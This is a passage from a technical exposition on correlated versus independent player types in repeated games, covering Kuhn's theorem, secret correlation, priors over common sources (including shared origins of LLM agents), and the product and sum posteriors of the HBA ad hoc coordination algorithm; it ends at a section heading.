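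If only one player moves at a time, independent types impose no restriction, because no two choices fall in the same round. The restriction therefore depends on how finely the record divides time. Suppose shop 2 changes its price on Monday and shop 3 matches it on Wednesday. In a weekly record, the two changes appear together, and the earlier weeks may not predict them. In a daily record, shop 3's change comes after shop 2's, so independent types can reproduce it as a reaction.

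### Kuhn's theorem

A theorem by the mathematician Harold Kuhn justifies replacing a player's whole list of types with one strategy. The encyclopedia article *Belief Learning* gives the version for repeated games with two players. For any belief about which behaviour strategy player 2 uses, a single behaviour strategy leads to the same probabilities for the course of play, whatever player 1 does.

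The formula for qⱼ shows how to build it by averaging the types' action probabilities after each history, with each type weighted by its probability given that history. Multiplying these averages over several rounds gives the original mixture's probability for the sequence, by the chain rule of probability.

Suppose player 2 plays Left with some fixed probability r in every round, and player 1 considers all values of r between 0 and 1 equally likely. There is then a type for each value of r. After t rounds in which player 2 has played Left n times, the average over these types is

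(n + 1)/(t + 2).

Player 1 expects Left with probability 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one Left and 3/4 after two. A player with a single type who followed this formula would behave the same way. For example, the single type plays Left in both of the first two rounds with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and averaging r² over all values of r also gives 1/3. Nobody could tell from a record of play whether a player drew r once and kept it or becomes more inclined towards Left each time they choose it.

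Adding types for a player therefore does not extend what a model with independent types can predict. The extra types can still be useful, because a short list of simple types is often easier to write down and update than one complicated strategy. They may also matter to a modeller who wants to know a player's payoffs as well as predict its actions.

Kuhn's theorem applies to one player at a time. Nyarko (1998), in *Bayesian learning and convergence to Nash equilibria without common priors*, uses it to represent the beliefs of an outside observer who never sees anyone's type. To combine the players' separate representations, Nyarko assumes that the players' types are independent under the observer's beliefs and that their strategies are independent given the types.

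One of Nyarko's examples shows why both are needed. Two players each receive a private, endless list of coin tosses and play one action on heads and the other on tails. Each player's type is its list, so a player who knows its own type knows all of its future actions. To everyone else, the player looks like someone who tosses a fair coin in every round. If the lists are independent, two independent fair coins describe the pair correctly, and the players make matching choices in half the rounds. If the example is changed so that both players receive the same list, a fair coin still describes each player correctly, but the players' choices always match, while two independent coins would match only half the time.

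### The pair who never choose alike

In Albrecht and colleagues' example, chance redraws the types of players 2 and 3 every round, and the two types never match. Independent types can't reproduce the resulting play, because the two players each choose A half the time but never choose the same action, and the history doesn't help predict which of them will play A next.

Two players with independent types can avoid each other just as reliably if player 2 plays A in odd rounds and B in even rounds, while player 3 does the opposite. Each player needs only one type, but anyone who knows the history can predict both actions.

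| | Turn-taking | Albrecht and colleagues' pair | Two independent fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each player plays A | half the time | half the time | half the time |
| How often the players match | never | never | half the time |
| Probability of A for each player, given the history | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Independent types can reproduce either the avoidance or the unpredictability. Given the history, let x be the probability that player 2 plays A, and y the probability that player 3 does. If the choices are independent, they match with probability

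xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

The chance of a match is zero only if one player is certain to play A and the other is certain to play B. With x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the players match 18% of the time. With x = y = 0.5, they match half the time, and the chance of no match in twenty rounds is about one in a million.

The mistake can cost money indefinitely. Suppose that in every round player 1 can take a safe payment of 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if players 2 and 3 match. A modeller who treats the types as independent, and has correctly learned that players 2 and 3 each play A half the time, values the bet at 0.5, but it is worth 0 because they never match. If player 1 follows the modeller's advice and takes the bet every round, player 1 will have won nothing after 100 rounds, instead of 40.

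More data about each player separately does not help, because the modeller's forecasts for each player are already right. Albrecht and colleagues show that a rule that updates beliefs about each player separately can settle on a probability of 0.25 for every combination of types. A modeller who assumed turn-taking would avoid this bet, but would be certain each round which player would choose A and would be wrong half the time.

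The loss arises because the bet depends on the combination of actions. If player 1 instead received 1 for each opponent who plays A, the average payment would be 1 whether or not the opponents' choices were correlated, so a player who cares only about the average would lose nothing by assuming independence. A player who dislikes risk might still turn down a good offer, because they would expect the payment to vary between 0 and 2, as it would with independent coins, when with this pair it is always exactly 1.

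### Can a change of payoffs remove the correlation?

Lin describes a transformation that seems to avoid the limit. It turns a game with correlated types into one where types are independent and all of a player's types are equally likely. To compensate, it multiplies player i's payoff by F(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ), the original probability of the others' types given i's own. Lin proves that the two games have the same solution in the cognitive hierarchy model and notes that Fudenberg and Tirole found a similar property for equilibrium. Lin concludes that assuming independent types loses no generality.

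Consider two players with two equally likely types each, where the types match with probability 0.8. In the transformed game, each player considers the other's two types equally likely, but the original payoffs are multiplied by 0.8 when the types match and by 0.2 when they do not. Every action's expected payoff is half its original value, so the same action is best.

The transformation moves the correlation from the probabilities into the payoffs. This is a convenient way to solve the game, but the modeller must already know the type distribution F to do it. Lin also uses F to turn the beliefs back into beliefs about the original game. Anyone who predicted play by drawing types independently from the transformed game would have the right strategy for each type but the wrong frequency for each combination of types.

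### When the record leaves something out

So far, the observer has seen everything that players react to. Albrecht and colleagues call full observability of states and actions a central assumption of their model. Without it, types that start out independent can become correlated in the observer's beliefs.

Suppose a manager employs two people. Each is a worker, who always works, or a shirker, who never does, with probability 1/2 and independently of the other. A person who works produces one unit. The manager sees only total output, and today it is one unit. Exactly one of the two must have worked:

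| | Player 3 is a worker | Player 3 is a shirker |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 is a worker | 0 | 0.5 |
| Player 2 is a shirker | 0.5 | 0 |

The types are now perfectly negatively correlated in the manager's beliefs, although independent lotteries assigned them. The table is the same as the one for the pair who never make the same choice.

The derivation fails at the second step, which requires the probability of the evidence to be a factor for player 2's type times a factor for player 3's type. Here the evidence is total output, and an output of one has probability 1 if the types differ and 0 if they are the same. No product of two such factors gives these probabilities. An output of zero or two would not cause this problem, since it reveals both types.

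A manager who updates beliefs about each employee separately still thinks each is a worker with probability 1/2, and so puts the chance that both are workers at 25%, when it is actually zero. Each employee knows their own type and can work out the other's from total output. A record of individual output would give the manager the same information, and the manager's joint belief would again be the product of the separate beliefs about each employee.

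The record can also omit something that happened before the players acted. Let z be a signal that players 2 and 3 see and the modeller does not, such as a traffic report. Even if the players choose independently given H and z, the modeller has to average over z:

P(a₂, a₃ | H) = Σ P(z | H) × q₂(a₂ | H, z) × q₃(a₃ | H, z).

In general this is not a product. Suppose the signal z is a coin toss, and player 2 plays A on heads while player 3 plays A on tails. Their play is then indistinguishable from that of Albrecht and colleagues' pair, even though each player has one fixed type. The formula has the same form as the earlier average over correlated types, with z in place of the pair of types. The modeller can therefore either record the signal and keep independent types, or leave it out and use correlated types that chance redraws each round. Recording the signal, where possible, gives better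 predictions because the modeller then knows which player will choose A.

Signals can also differ between players. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) considers repeated games in which each player sees only a private, noisy signal about past play, and no single player's action has much effect on the signals. Players do not know what their opponents have seen, but each can use its own signals to guess. Because the signals may be correlated, under the theorem for this case play in every round must be close to a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, rather than a Nash equilibrium.

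### Secret correlation

Players can also use gaps in what an opponent sees to correlate their actions deliberately. Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to...*, illustrate this with two lovers and a chaperone, the duenna. Each of the three goes to a garden bridge or a woodcutter's cottage. The lovers succeed if they choose the same place and the duenna chooses the other.

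If the lovers toss separate coins, they choose the same place half the time, and the duenna is elsewhere in half of those cases, so they succeed with probability 1/4. If they could secretly agree on a place at random, they would succeed with probability 1/2.

When the game repeats and everyone sees all past actions, the lovers cannot do better than 1/4 against a duenna who foresees their strategies. All three have the same information, and given that information the lovers' next choices are independent. The duenna could infer from the history any plan that the lovers could. Gossner and Hörner show several ways in which less complete information changes this result.

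In one example, the duenna sees everything the lovers do. The lovers see each other's choices, but instead of the duenna's choice they both see the same fake report, "bridge" or "cottage" at random, from which they learn nothing about her. But after the first round, they can both go wherever the last report pointed and succeed half the time. A modeller with a complete record of everyone's actions would still lack the reports, as the duenna does.

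Another example needs no private reports. After each round, all three players hear only whether the lovers chose the same place. In odd rounds, the lovers toss separate coins. If their choices match, each knows where they both were and returns there in the next round, while the duenna knows only that they will be together. If their choices don't match, they toss coins again. In even rounds they succeed with probability 1/2 after a match and 1/4 otherwise, for an average of 3/8. Each lover combines the public announcement with private knowledge of their own choice, as the two employees did with total output. The game theorist Ehud Lehrer called correlation that players create from their own past play "internal correlation".

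The lovers can keep their advantage even when all players have nearly complete information about each other's actions. Gossner and Hörner construct signals that identify the others' actions correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. Each signal also comes in one of two versions, and the version carries no information about actions. The lovers usually receive the same version, and the duenna cannot tell which. If they use the version to decide where to meet, they succeed with probability (1 − ε)/2, which approaches 1/2 as errors become rare. If the signals can report only the others' actions and are nearly always correct for every player, the advantage shrinks to zero as the error probability does.

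A player can sometimes detect correlation between opponents' signals that the opponents cannot use against that player. In another of Gossner and Hörner's examples, each of three players receives one of two signals. Given either of player 3's signals, the signals of players 1 and 2 are correlated. But player 3 can blur its own signal with a random device that reports the true signal with probability 4/5 and the other one with probability 1/5. Given the blurred signal, the other two players' signals are independent. By acting only on the blurred signal, player 3 can therefore guarantee the same payoff as against opponents who choose independently. The example doesn't rule out that player 3 might do better in a particular game by using the full signal and taking the correlation into account.

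Players may have to give up present payoffs to create secret correlation. In the duenna game, the lovers have to toss separate coins to generate a secret, and in those rounds they succeed only a quarter of the time. Gossner and Tomala (2007), in *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, calculate the most that a team can guarantee itself in a class of such games when it optimally balances present payoffs against generating signals for later use. In their model, the team sees the signals that its opponent receives. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) simplifies their proof and finds that the team can guarantee just as much without seeing those signals.

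Forgetting part of the history has a similar effect to not seeing it. In *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, each player can recall only a fixed number of past rounds. Players may be able to correlate their actions when punishing an opponent with a shorter memory, but the correlation is at most proportional to the ratio of their recall to the opponent's.

A modeller who uses only recent rounds to save computation can run into the same problem. Suppose player 1 tosses a coin every round, player 2 repeats player 1's result from 20 rounds earlier, and player 3 plays the opposite of that result. Players 2 and 3 have independent types and react only to the public record. But to a modeller who keeps only the last ten rounds, each of them looks like a fair coin, and their actions never match.

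## Choosing a prior when players may share a common source

Fixed types are trivially independent once chance has assigned them, so nobody can detect a correlation between them from the record of a single game, however long. Suppose two shops are both copiers. They may have hired the same consultant or taken up copying separately, but their prices look the same either way.

When types are fixed, independence can be wrong only as a prior, a belief held before play about which combinations of types to expect. A player with the wrong prior starts with the wrong odds and corrects them as evidence arrives. How much the error harms the player depends on what they have to decide before then, and on whether the evidence arrives at all.

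### A venture with two partners

Each round, player 1 can pay 1 for a venture that returns 3 if players 2 and 3 both cooperate, and nothing otherwise. A partner of type A cooperates with probability 0.9 and a partner of type B with probability 0.1. Player 1 thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that the partners have a common source, such as the same training, that makes them both As or both Bs with even odds. Otherwise their types are independent, again with even odds. The probability of two As is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, and the full prior is:

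| | Player 3 is A | Player 3 is B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 is A | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Player 2 is B | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each partner is an A half the time, so a modeller who has the right probabilities for each partner but assumes independence assigns 0.25 to every cell.

Two As both cooperate with probability 0.81, two Bs with probability 0.01, and an A and a B with probability 0.09. Under the common-source prior, the chance that both partners cooperate is 0.45 × 0.81 + 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.378. Under independence it is 0.25. The two priors therefore recommend different choices:

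| | Common-source prior | Independent prior |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners cooperate in the first round | 0.378 | 0.25 |
| Expected profit from the venture | 0.134 | −0.25 |
| Both are As, after both cooperate once | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Player 3 is an A, after only player 2 has been seen to cooperate | 0.82 | 0.5 |

Player 1 does not need to know the 0.8 exactly. If the probability of a common source is s, both partners cooperate with probability 0.25 + 0.16s. The venture is worth taking when this exceeds 1/3, which happens when s is above about 0.52, so player 1 only has to judge whether a common source is at least slightly more likely than not.

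Assuming independence can make player 1 too pessimistic or too optimistic, so it is not a cautious default. Here it makes player 1 too pessimistic because the venture needs both partners to cooperate. If one cooperating partner were enough, independence would put the chance of success at 0.75, compared with 0.622 under the common-source prior. Someone who assumes independence when hiring a second partner as a backup for the first would therefore overestimate the protection.

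A common source also lets player 1 learn about one partner from the other (last row of the table). Under either prior, seeing player 2 cooperate once raises the probability that player 2 is an A to 0.9. With an independent prior, the probability that player 3 is an A stays at 0.5. Under the common-source prior, player 3 has the same type as player 2 with probability 0.9, so that probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Similarly, someone who saw what one of Aumann's two business-school graduates did would have a better idea of what the other would do.

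### How long a wrong prior matters

By Bayes' rule, we can get the posterior under the common-source prior by multiplying each combination's probability in the independent posterior by the ratio of its common-source prior to its independent prior, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. The ratio is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 when the partners' types are equal and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 when they differ. These ratios stay the same throughout the game, while the evidence accumulates.

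In this example, knowing about the common source multiplies the odds that the partners' types are equal by 1.8/0.2 = 9. Observing one partner cooperate once raises the odds that this partner is an A by the same factor. If both partners are As and cooperate every round, player 1 is one round behind with the independent prior, because after two rounds they are as sure that player 3 matches player 2 as they would have been after one round with the common-source prior. If the partners' types differ and each plays its more likely action, player 1 is one round ahead with the independent prior.

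If player 1 sees both partners' actions in the first round, the recommended choice in the second round is the same under both priors, whatever the partners did. The recommendations can differ again if the evidence cancels out, for example if both partners cooperate in one round and defect in the next.

Albrecht and colleagues give a more general reason for optimism. They prove that an agent facing fixed types will eventually predict future play as accurately as one likes, if the true types are on its list and it gave every type on the list a positive prior probability. An independent prior multiplies these positive probabilities, so it never rules out the true combination. A modeller who is certain of a common source and gives unequal types probability 0 can never learn that the partners differ. If a modeller has to choose between these two priors, independence is safer because evidence can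 correct it if it is wrong.

The theorem doesn't help a player who has to decide before seeing anything, or who meets new partners every time. It also doesn't guarantee that the player will see the actions that would reveal a mistake. Suppose player 1 observes the partners only if the venture goes ahead. With the independent prior, a player 1 who considers only the current round declines, learns nothing and declines again in every later round. If both partners are As, player 1 gives up an average of 3 × 0.81 − 1 = 1.43 per round.

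Planning ahead can prevent this. Suppose two rounds are left. Under the independent prior, trying the venture loses 0.25 on average in the first round. But with probability 0.25 both partners cooperate, and player 1 then expects the second round to be worth about 1.02. The two rounds together are worth about 0.004, so the venture is just worth trying. The agent that Albrecht and colleagues study plans this way. It already considers what each action might reveal about the other players, so it doesn't need a separate rule for experimenting.

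### Early choices with lasting effects

Even a player who quickly learns the truth may not recover from early mistakes. Albrecht and colleagues tested how much priors matter in 78 repeated games with two players who each have two actions. These are all the distinct games of this size in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. In 21 of them both players like the same outcome best, and in the other 57 their favorites differ.

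The agent had a list of ten types for its opponent: the true one and nine others generated at random. Some opponents were themselves randomly generated types, and those games lasted 100 rounds. Others tried to learn the agent's behaviour, and those games lasted 10,000 rounds. Albrecht and colleagues compared ten automatic ways of setting the prior:

- The uniform prior gave every type the same probability.
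- The random prior put almost all the probability on half of the types, chosen at random.
- Four priors favoured types according to the payoffs the agent could expect if it played its best against them. One used the agent's own payoff, one the opponent's, one the sum of the two and one their product.
- Four priors used the same measures but minimised the expected loss from planning against the wrong type.

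The agent often identified the opponent's true type after three to five rounds, and usually within twenty. Its long-run average payoffs still differed between priors, and many of the differences were statistically significant. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors can lead the agent to take different first actions, before it has identified the opponent's type. The opponent adapts to these actions, the agent responds, and play can settle into a different pattern with different payoffs.

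Looking further ahead sometimes reduced the effect of the prior, because the agent could see how to steer play back to a better course. In other cases it increased the effect. If the types on the agent's list differ only in later rounds, a short-sighted agent may choose the same first action under two priors, while one that looks ahead to those rounds may choose differently.

The prior favouring types good for the agent tended to raise the agent's payoffs, and the prior favouring types good for the opponent tended to raise the opponent's. The random prior had no consistent effect, so the gains did not come just from concentrating on fewer types. The priors did not affect who the opponent was, and Albrecht and colleagues suggest that the agent benefits from a kind of optimism, in which it first acts as though the opponent were of a favourable type and soon finds out if this is wrong. A modeller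 who cares only about payoffs may therefore do better with a prior that does not match the true frequencies of types.

The experiment does not test correlation between opponents' types, because the agent faced only one opponent. But the same mechanism could make a mistake about correlation permanent. Suppose both partners in the venture are type A players who stop cooperating for good the first time player 1 declines. With the independent prior, player 1 declines at once if it considers only the current round. The partners never cooperate again, so learning their types no longer helps player 1.

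### Moving the correlation into the payoffs

Economists argue that a modeller can always use an independent prior by changing the payoffs to match. Lin's transformation, described earlier, is a special case in which the types are equally likely. Lin notes that it resembles an observation by the economist Roger Myerson, who wrote *Bayesian Equilibrium and Incentive-Compatibility* (1985), an introduction to games with incomplete information.

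For the general version, let P be the true type distribution, and let q be any product distribution that gives positive probability to every combination that is possible under P. Multiply player i's payoff uᵢ by the ratio P(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ)/q(θ₋ᵢ), and call the result ûᵢ. Then for any plan of player i and any strategies of the others,

Σ q(θ₋ᵢ) × ûᵢ = Σ q(θ₋ᵢ) × [P(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ)/q(θ₋ᵢ)] × uᵢ = Σ P(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) × uᵢ.

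Every type of player i thus expects the same payoff from each plan in both games, so the same plans are best and the two games have the same equilibria.

In the venture, the ratios are again 1.8 and 0.2. When the partners' types are equal, player 1 now pays 1.8 and receives 5.4 if both cooperate. When the types differ, these amounts are 0.2 and 0.6. Averaged over the four equally likely combinations of types, the expected profit is 0.134, the same as under the common-source prior.

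Player 1's payoff originally depended only on what the partners did, but now it also depends on their types. When both partners cooperate, the profit is 3.6 if their types are equal and 0.4 if they differ, and player 1 cannot tell which is the case. Albrecht and colleagues' model does not allow such payoffs, because in it a player's payoff depends only on the state, everyone's actions and the player's own type.

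As before, the modeller must already know P. A forecaster who drew types from q would also predict that both partners cooperate 25% of the time instead of 37.8%. When types already contain strategies, the modeller uses the type distribution only to forecast the other players, so reweighting the payoffs does not help.

### What the types include

Whether independence is plausible also depends on how much a type includes. Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, distinguishes payoff types from full types. A payoff type includes only the private information that directly affects a player's own payoff, such as what an object is worth to a bidder, while a full type includes everything the player knows. Csóka considers independent payoff types a much more reasonable assumption than independent full types.

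Suppose shops 2 and 3 have separate suppliers and unrelated costs, but shop 2 has just hired shop 3's former purchasing manager. Their payoff types are independent, but their full types are not, because shop 2 knows shop 3's costs. If shop 2 cuts its price only when it knows that shop 3's costs are high enough for the cut to drive shop 3 out of business, then a low price at shop 2 is evidence that shop 3's costs are high. A third shop that updates its beliefs about each competitor separately will miss this.

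According to Csóka, independence is a much stronger assumption in a game that unfolds over time than in an auction. In a long game, it implies that players cannot reveal anything to each other about their past types outside the public record.

Csóka shows how much can depend on this using a payment scheme by the economists Susan Athey and Ilya Segal, which is meant to make participants report their private information truthfully. Two participants, Blue and Red, repeatedly report how likely they are to end up placing a high value on a project. The payments work like a market in which Blue's report is a quantity of some good and the price depends on Red's last report. If Blue knows nothing about Red beyond that report, Blue expects the price to stay the same on average and gains nothing by misreporting. But Csóka argues that if there is even a tiny probability that Blue expects a slight change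 in the price, no equilibrium is close to truthful reporting, and both participants instead alternate between high and low reports.

This fragility is specific to one scheme. Csóka proposes another that needs less independence, requiring only that each participant's new payoff type be independent of what the others know at that moment, given the participant's own previous type and the last public decision.

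When types fix behaviour, as they do for Albrecht and colleagues, they have to include everything that shapes a player's choices apart from the public record and private randomisation. Unrelated payoffs are then not enough to justify independence, because two players who want different things may still have learned to play from the same teacher.

### Common sources among AI agents

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, list possible common sources for agents built on language models, including shared designs, the same underlying model and overlapping training data. They conclude that one should not take the independence of such agents' decisions for granted. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that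 both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may reflect tempting wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using the other models' mistakes as a baseline. They still found that pairs of models whose answers to unrelated prompts had a more similar structure tended to share more wrong answers, although the relationship was modest. Because of shared errors, a panel of nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) carried only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

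Agents that make the same mistakes on test questions may still behave differently in games, where the evidence of similarity is more mixed. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games and found that the company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. In the prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, with large changes between generations, so a shared company can be strong or very weak evidence that two agents will act alike. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), which also tested models in strategic games, models of similar ability agreed on identical prompts more often than models from the same lab did. A modeller setting a prior for such agents should therefore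 ask which model and version each one runs on, and should not treat agents from different companies as independent by default.

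## Updating beliefs about types from observed actions

After each round, the modeller needs a rule for updating beliefs about the other players' types from their observed actions. The right rule depends on whether types are fixed or redrawn and whether they are independent.

### How the algorithm uses beliefs

Albrecht and colleagues study updating rules as part of an algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA. It controls one player in a group whose other members it has never met. The name combines Harsanyi's types with the mathematician Richard Bellman's equation for planning ahead. The agent in the 78 repeated games described earlier used this algorithm, which works as follows:

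1. The designer supplies a list of hypothesised types for each other player. The types can be written by hand, generated automatically or extracted from past data.
2. After each round, HBA updates its beliefs about which of these types the players have.
3. HBA then works through the possible courses of future play, weights each by its probability, and picks the action with the highest expected long-term payoff.

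Let player 1 be the agent. If types are independent, its beliefs are

Pr(θ₂, …, θₙ | H) = Pr₂(θ₂ | H) × … × Prₙ(θₙ | H).

Each Prⱼ(θⱼ | H) is proportional to Pⱼ(θⱼ) × Lⱼ(H | θⱼ), where Pⱼ is the prior and the likelihood Lⱼ scores how well the type fits player j's actions so far. The expected payoff of action a₁ is

E(a₁ | H) = Σ Pr(θ₂, …, θₙ | H) × [π₂(H, a₂, θ₂) × … × πₙ(H, aₙ, θₙ)] × Q(a | H),

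where the sum runs over all combinations of the others' types and actions. Q(a | H) is what player 1 expects to earn if the players choose the combination a now and player 1 then plays as well as it can.

Both formulas contain a product over players, but only the product of beliefs assumes that types are independent. The product of action probabilities requires only that players randomise separately given the history and their types, which is true in this model even if the types are correlated. A designer who expects correlated types therefore has to replace the product of beliefs with a joint belief about whole combinations of types, but can keep the planning formula as it is.

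Planning also requires beliefs about future histories. Albrecht and colleagues update the beliefs along each imagined course of play. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2014), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, define a version that keeps the current beliefs throughout the plan. Suppose player 2 is equally likely to be a type that always plays A or a type that always plays B. The chance of seeing two As in a row is 1/2, but planning without updating gives 1/4, as if the type were redrawn each round. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, describe the same shortcut and explain that it leads to worse plans because it ignores what future actions will reveal.

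### Multiplying the evidence

The product posterior is ordinary Bayesian updating for fixed types. A type's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to the player's actual actions:

Lⱼ(H | θⱼ) = ∏ πⱼ(Hᵗ, aⱼᵗ, θⱼ),

with one factor for each past round t, where Hᵗ is the history before that round. As *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) points out, the order of multiplication does not matter, so a modeller can process observations one at a time without giving later ones more or less weight. Each posterior serves as the prior for the next observation.

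The convergence result for fixed types described earlier is Theorem 1 of Albrecht and colleagues, and it applies to this rule. In precise terms, for any ε > 0 there is a time after which

(1 − ε) × forecast probability ≤ true probability ≤ (1 + ε) × forecast probability

for every continuation of the game that can really happen. To prove this, they treat the environment as an extra player whose actions are the changes of state, which lets them apply an existing theorem about learning in repeated games.

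An agent can predict actions correctly while believing in the wrong type. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, player 2 chooses C whenever player 1 chose C in the previous round. If player 1 chose D, player 2 switches to D for good with probability λ, which is 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. Suppose the agent initially considers the two types equally likely, tries D once, and sees player 2 switch at once. This switch is five times as likely under λ = 0.5, so the agent gives that type a probability of 5/6. Both types always play D from then on, so the agent can learn nothing more about λ. If the true value is 0.1, the agent will favour the wrong type forever while predicting every later action correctly.

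If the agent never tries D, it keeps its even odds and expects a single D to cause a permanent switch with probability 0.3, when the true probability is either 0.1 or 0.5. The theorem does not rule out this error, because it covers only courses of play that the agent's own choices make possible.

The product posterior can become undefined when types are redrawn. Suppose type A always plays A, type B always plays B, and player 2's type is drawn with even odds in every round. Once both actions have appeared, the likelihood of the observed play is zero under either type, so the posterior is zero divided by zero. The probability that this happens within five rounds is 15/16.

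If types can make mistakes, no type's probability falls to zero, but the agent can still become almost certain of a wrong type. If each type plays its usual action 90% of the time, every A multiplies the odds in favour of type A by 9, and every B divides them by 9. After 53 As and 47 Bs, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are 9⁶, or 531,441 to 1. The agent is practically certain that player 2 is type A and expects another A with probability 0.9, although the true probability is 0.5.

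If there is only one other player, the designer can fix this by adding a type that tosses a coin. By Kuhn's theorem, this type reproduces the behavior of the redrawn types exactly, and the product posterior will converge to it. For the two players who never choose the same action, adding a coin-tossing type for each gives the correct frequencies of each player's actions, but the model still predicts that their actions will match half the time.

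### Adding the evidence

The sum posterior replaces multiplication with addition:

Lⱼ(H | θⱼ) = Σ πⱼ(Hᵗ, aⱼᵗ, θⱼ).

If an observed action has probability zero under a type, that type's score stays the same in that round. In the example with types A and B, each type's score is the number of times player 2 has played that type's action, so the beliefs approach the true probability of 1/2 for each type.

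The rule comes from the experiments with people mentioned earlier. In *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Albrecht (2015) used visitors to a science exhibition in London to test a version that gives recent actions more weight. With the settings used, only the last six actions counted. Of the 427 participants, 186 played the prisoner's dilemma and 241 played rock-paper-scissors, in matches of 20 rounds against HBA and against another learning algorithm. HBA had only five or six simple types for each game.

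HBA earned about as much as the other algorithms in both games. In rock-paper-scissors it won 53.7% of its games, compared with 44.0% for its rival. Albrecht credits this to HBA detecting changes of type sooner. HBA estimated that people in that game kept a type for an average of only 2.5 rounds. But the experiment compared whole algorithms, so it does not show how much the updating rule contributed.

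The same thesis compares the rules more directly in a simulation where two agents collected food on a grid and one of them changed type every 10 to 20 steps. HBA collected its payoffs more efficiently with the weighted sum than with the product posterior, whether the product covered the whole history or only the last nine steps. With the weighted sum, it also did as well as a version of HBA that always knew the other agent's current type.

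The sum posterior can fail to settle on the true type when types are hard to tell apart. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which player 2 has a fixed type that always plays A, and the only other candidate type plays A or B with equal probability. After m rounds, the true type's score is m and the other type's is m/2, so the sum posterior stays at 2/3 and 1/3 however long the game lasts. An agent that uses it expects B in one round out of six, although player 2 never plays B. Under the product posterior, the probability of the true type passes 99.9% after ten rounds.

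Nor does the rule work for these two types if they are redrawn. Let p be the true probability of the type that always plays A. Player 2 then plays A in a fraction (1 + p)/2 of the rounds, and the sum posterior for that type approaches

(1 + p)/(2 + p).

This is always between 1/2 and 2/3. If the type never occurs, the agent still gives it a probability of 1/2.

### When the sum posterior works

Albrecht and colleagues use two measures to say when the sum posterior converges to the true type distribution. Both are averages over the rounds played so far and lie between 0 and 1.

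- Average overlap measures how much a player's types resemble each other. In each round, take the average probability that the listed types gave to the player's actual action, but count the round as 0 if fewer than two types gave that action a positive probability.
- Average stochasticity measures how randomly the types act. In each round, find the probability of each type's most likely action, subtract it from 1, and divide by 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of actions. Then average over the types. A type that always knows what it will do scores 0, and one that chooses uniformly at random scores 1.

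For the type that always plays A and the coin-tosser, the overlap is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and the stochasticity is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. By Theorem 2, the sum posterior approaches the true distribution if that distribution is a product and both measures go to zero for every other player as the game continues.

The reason lies in how fast the scores grow. For simplicity, suppose the types' action probabilities are the same in every round. On average, type θ gains

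Σ Υⱼ(θ′) × M(θ, θ′)

per round, where the sum runs over all of player j's types θ′. M(θ, θ′) is the probability that θ and θ′ would pick the same action if they chose separately. We want this gain to equal Υⱼ(θ), the true probability of θ. That requires M to be 0 for two different types, which is what zero overlap ensures, and M(θ, θ) to be 1, which requires that the type does not randomise.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose shop 2's type is redrawn each week and is a copier with probability 0.9 and otherwise a type that always charges Low. Shop 1 sets its price by tossing a coin. Neither type randomises, but whenever shop 1 has just charged Low, both types would charge Low, so both gain a point. The copier gains 0.95 points a week on average and the other type gains 0.55, so the sum posterior on the copier approaches 0.63 instead of 0.9.

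Suppose one type always plays A, another plays B or C with equal probability, and each type is drawn in half the rounds. The two types never play the same action. But the sum posterior adds up the probability of each observed action under each type, so the first type gains one point whenever it is drawn, while the second gains only half a point. The posterior therefore approaches 2/3 for the first type and 1/3 for the second, instead of the correct 1/2 for each.

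Albrecht and colleagues argue that both conditions are practical. Many learning agents randomise at first to explore and then settle down, and the measures only need to vanish in the long run. They also advise against listing types that behave alike, because these slow planning and add little. But types that behave alike in most situations can still differ in an important one. In the exhibition's prisoner's dilemma, the list included a type that always cooperates, one that retaliates after a single defection and one that retaliates after two in a row. All three behave identically against a player who always cooperates, so the difference matters only to a player considering defection.

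The theorem also needs a uniform prior, a condition that Albrecht and colleagues do not state. The rule multiplies each score by the prior. Because the scores grow in proportion to the true probabilities, the prior's effect does not fade, and the beliefs approach Pⱼ(θⱼ) × Υⱼ(θⱼ), rescaled to sum to 1. With the redrawn types A and B and a prior of 0.8 on type A, the agent's belief in type A approaches 0.8 instead of the true 0.5. The problem doesn't arise in their examples, which all use uniform priors.

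### Scoring whole combinations

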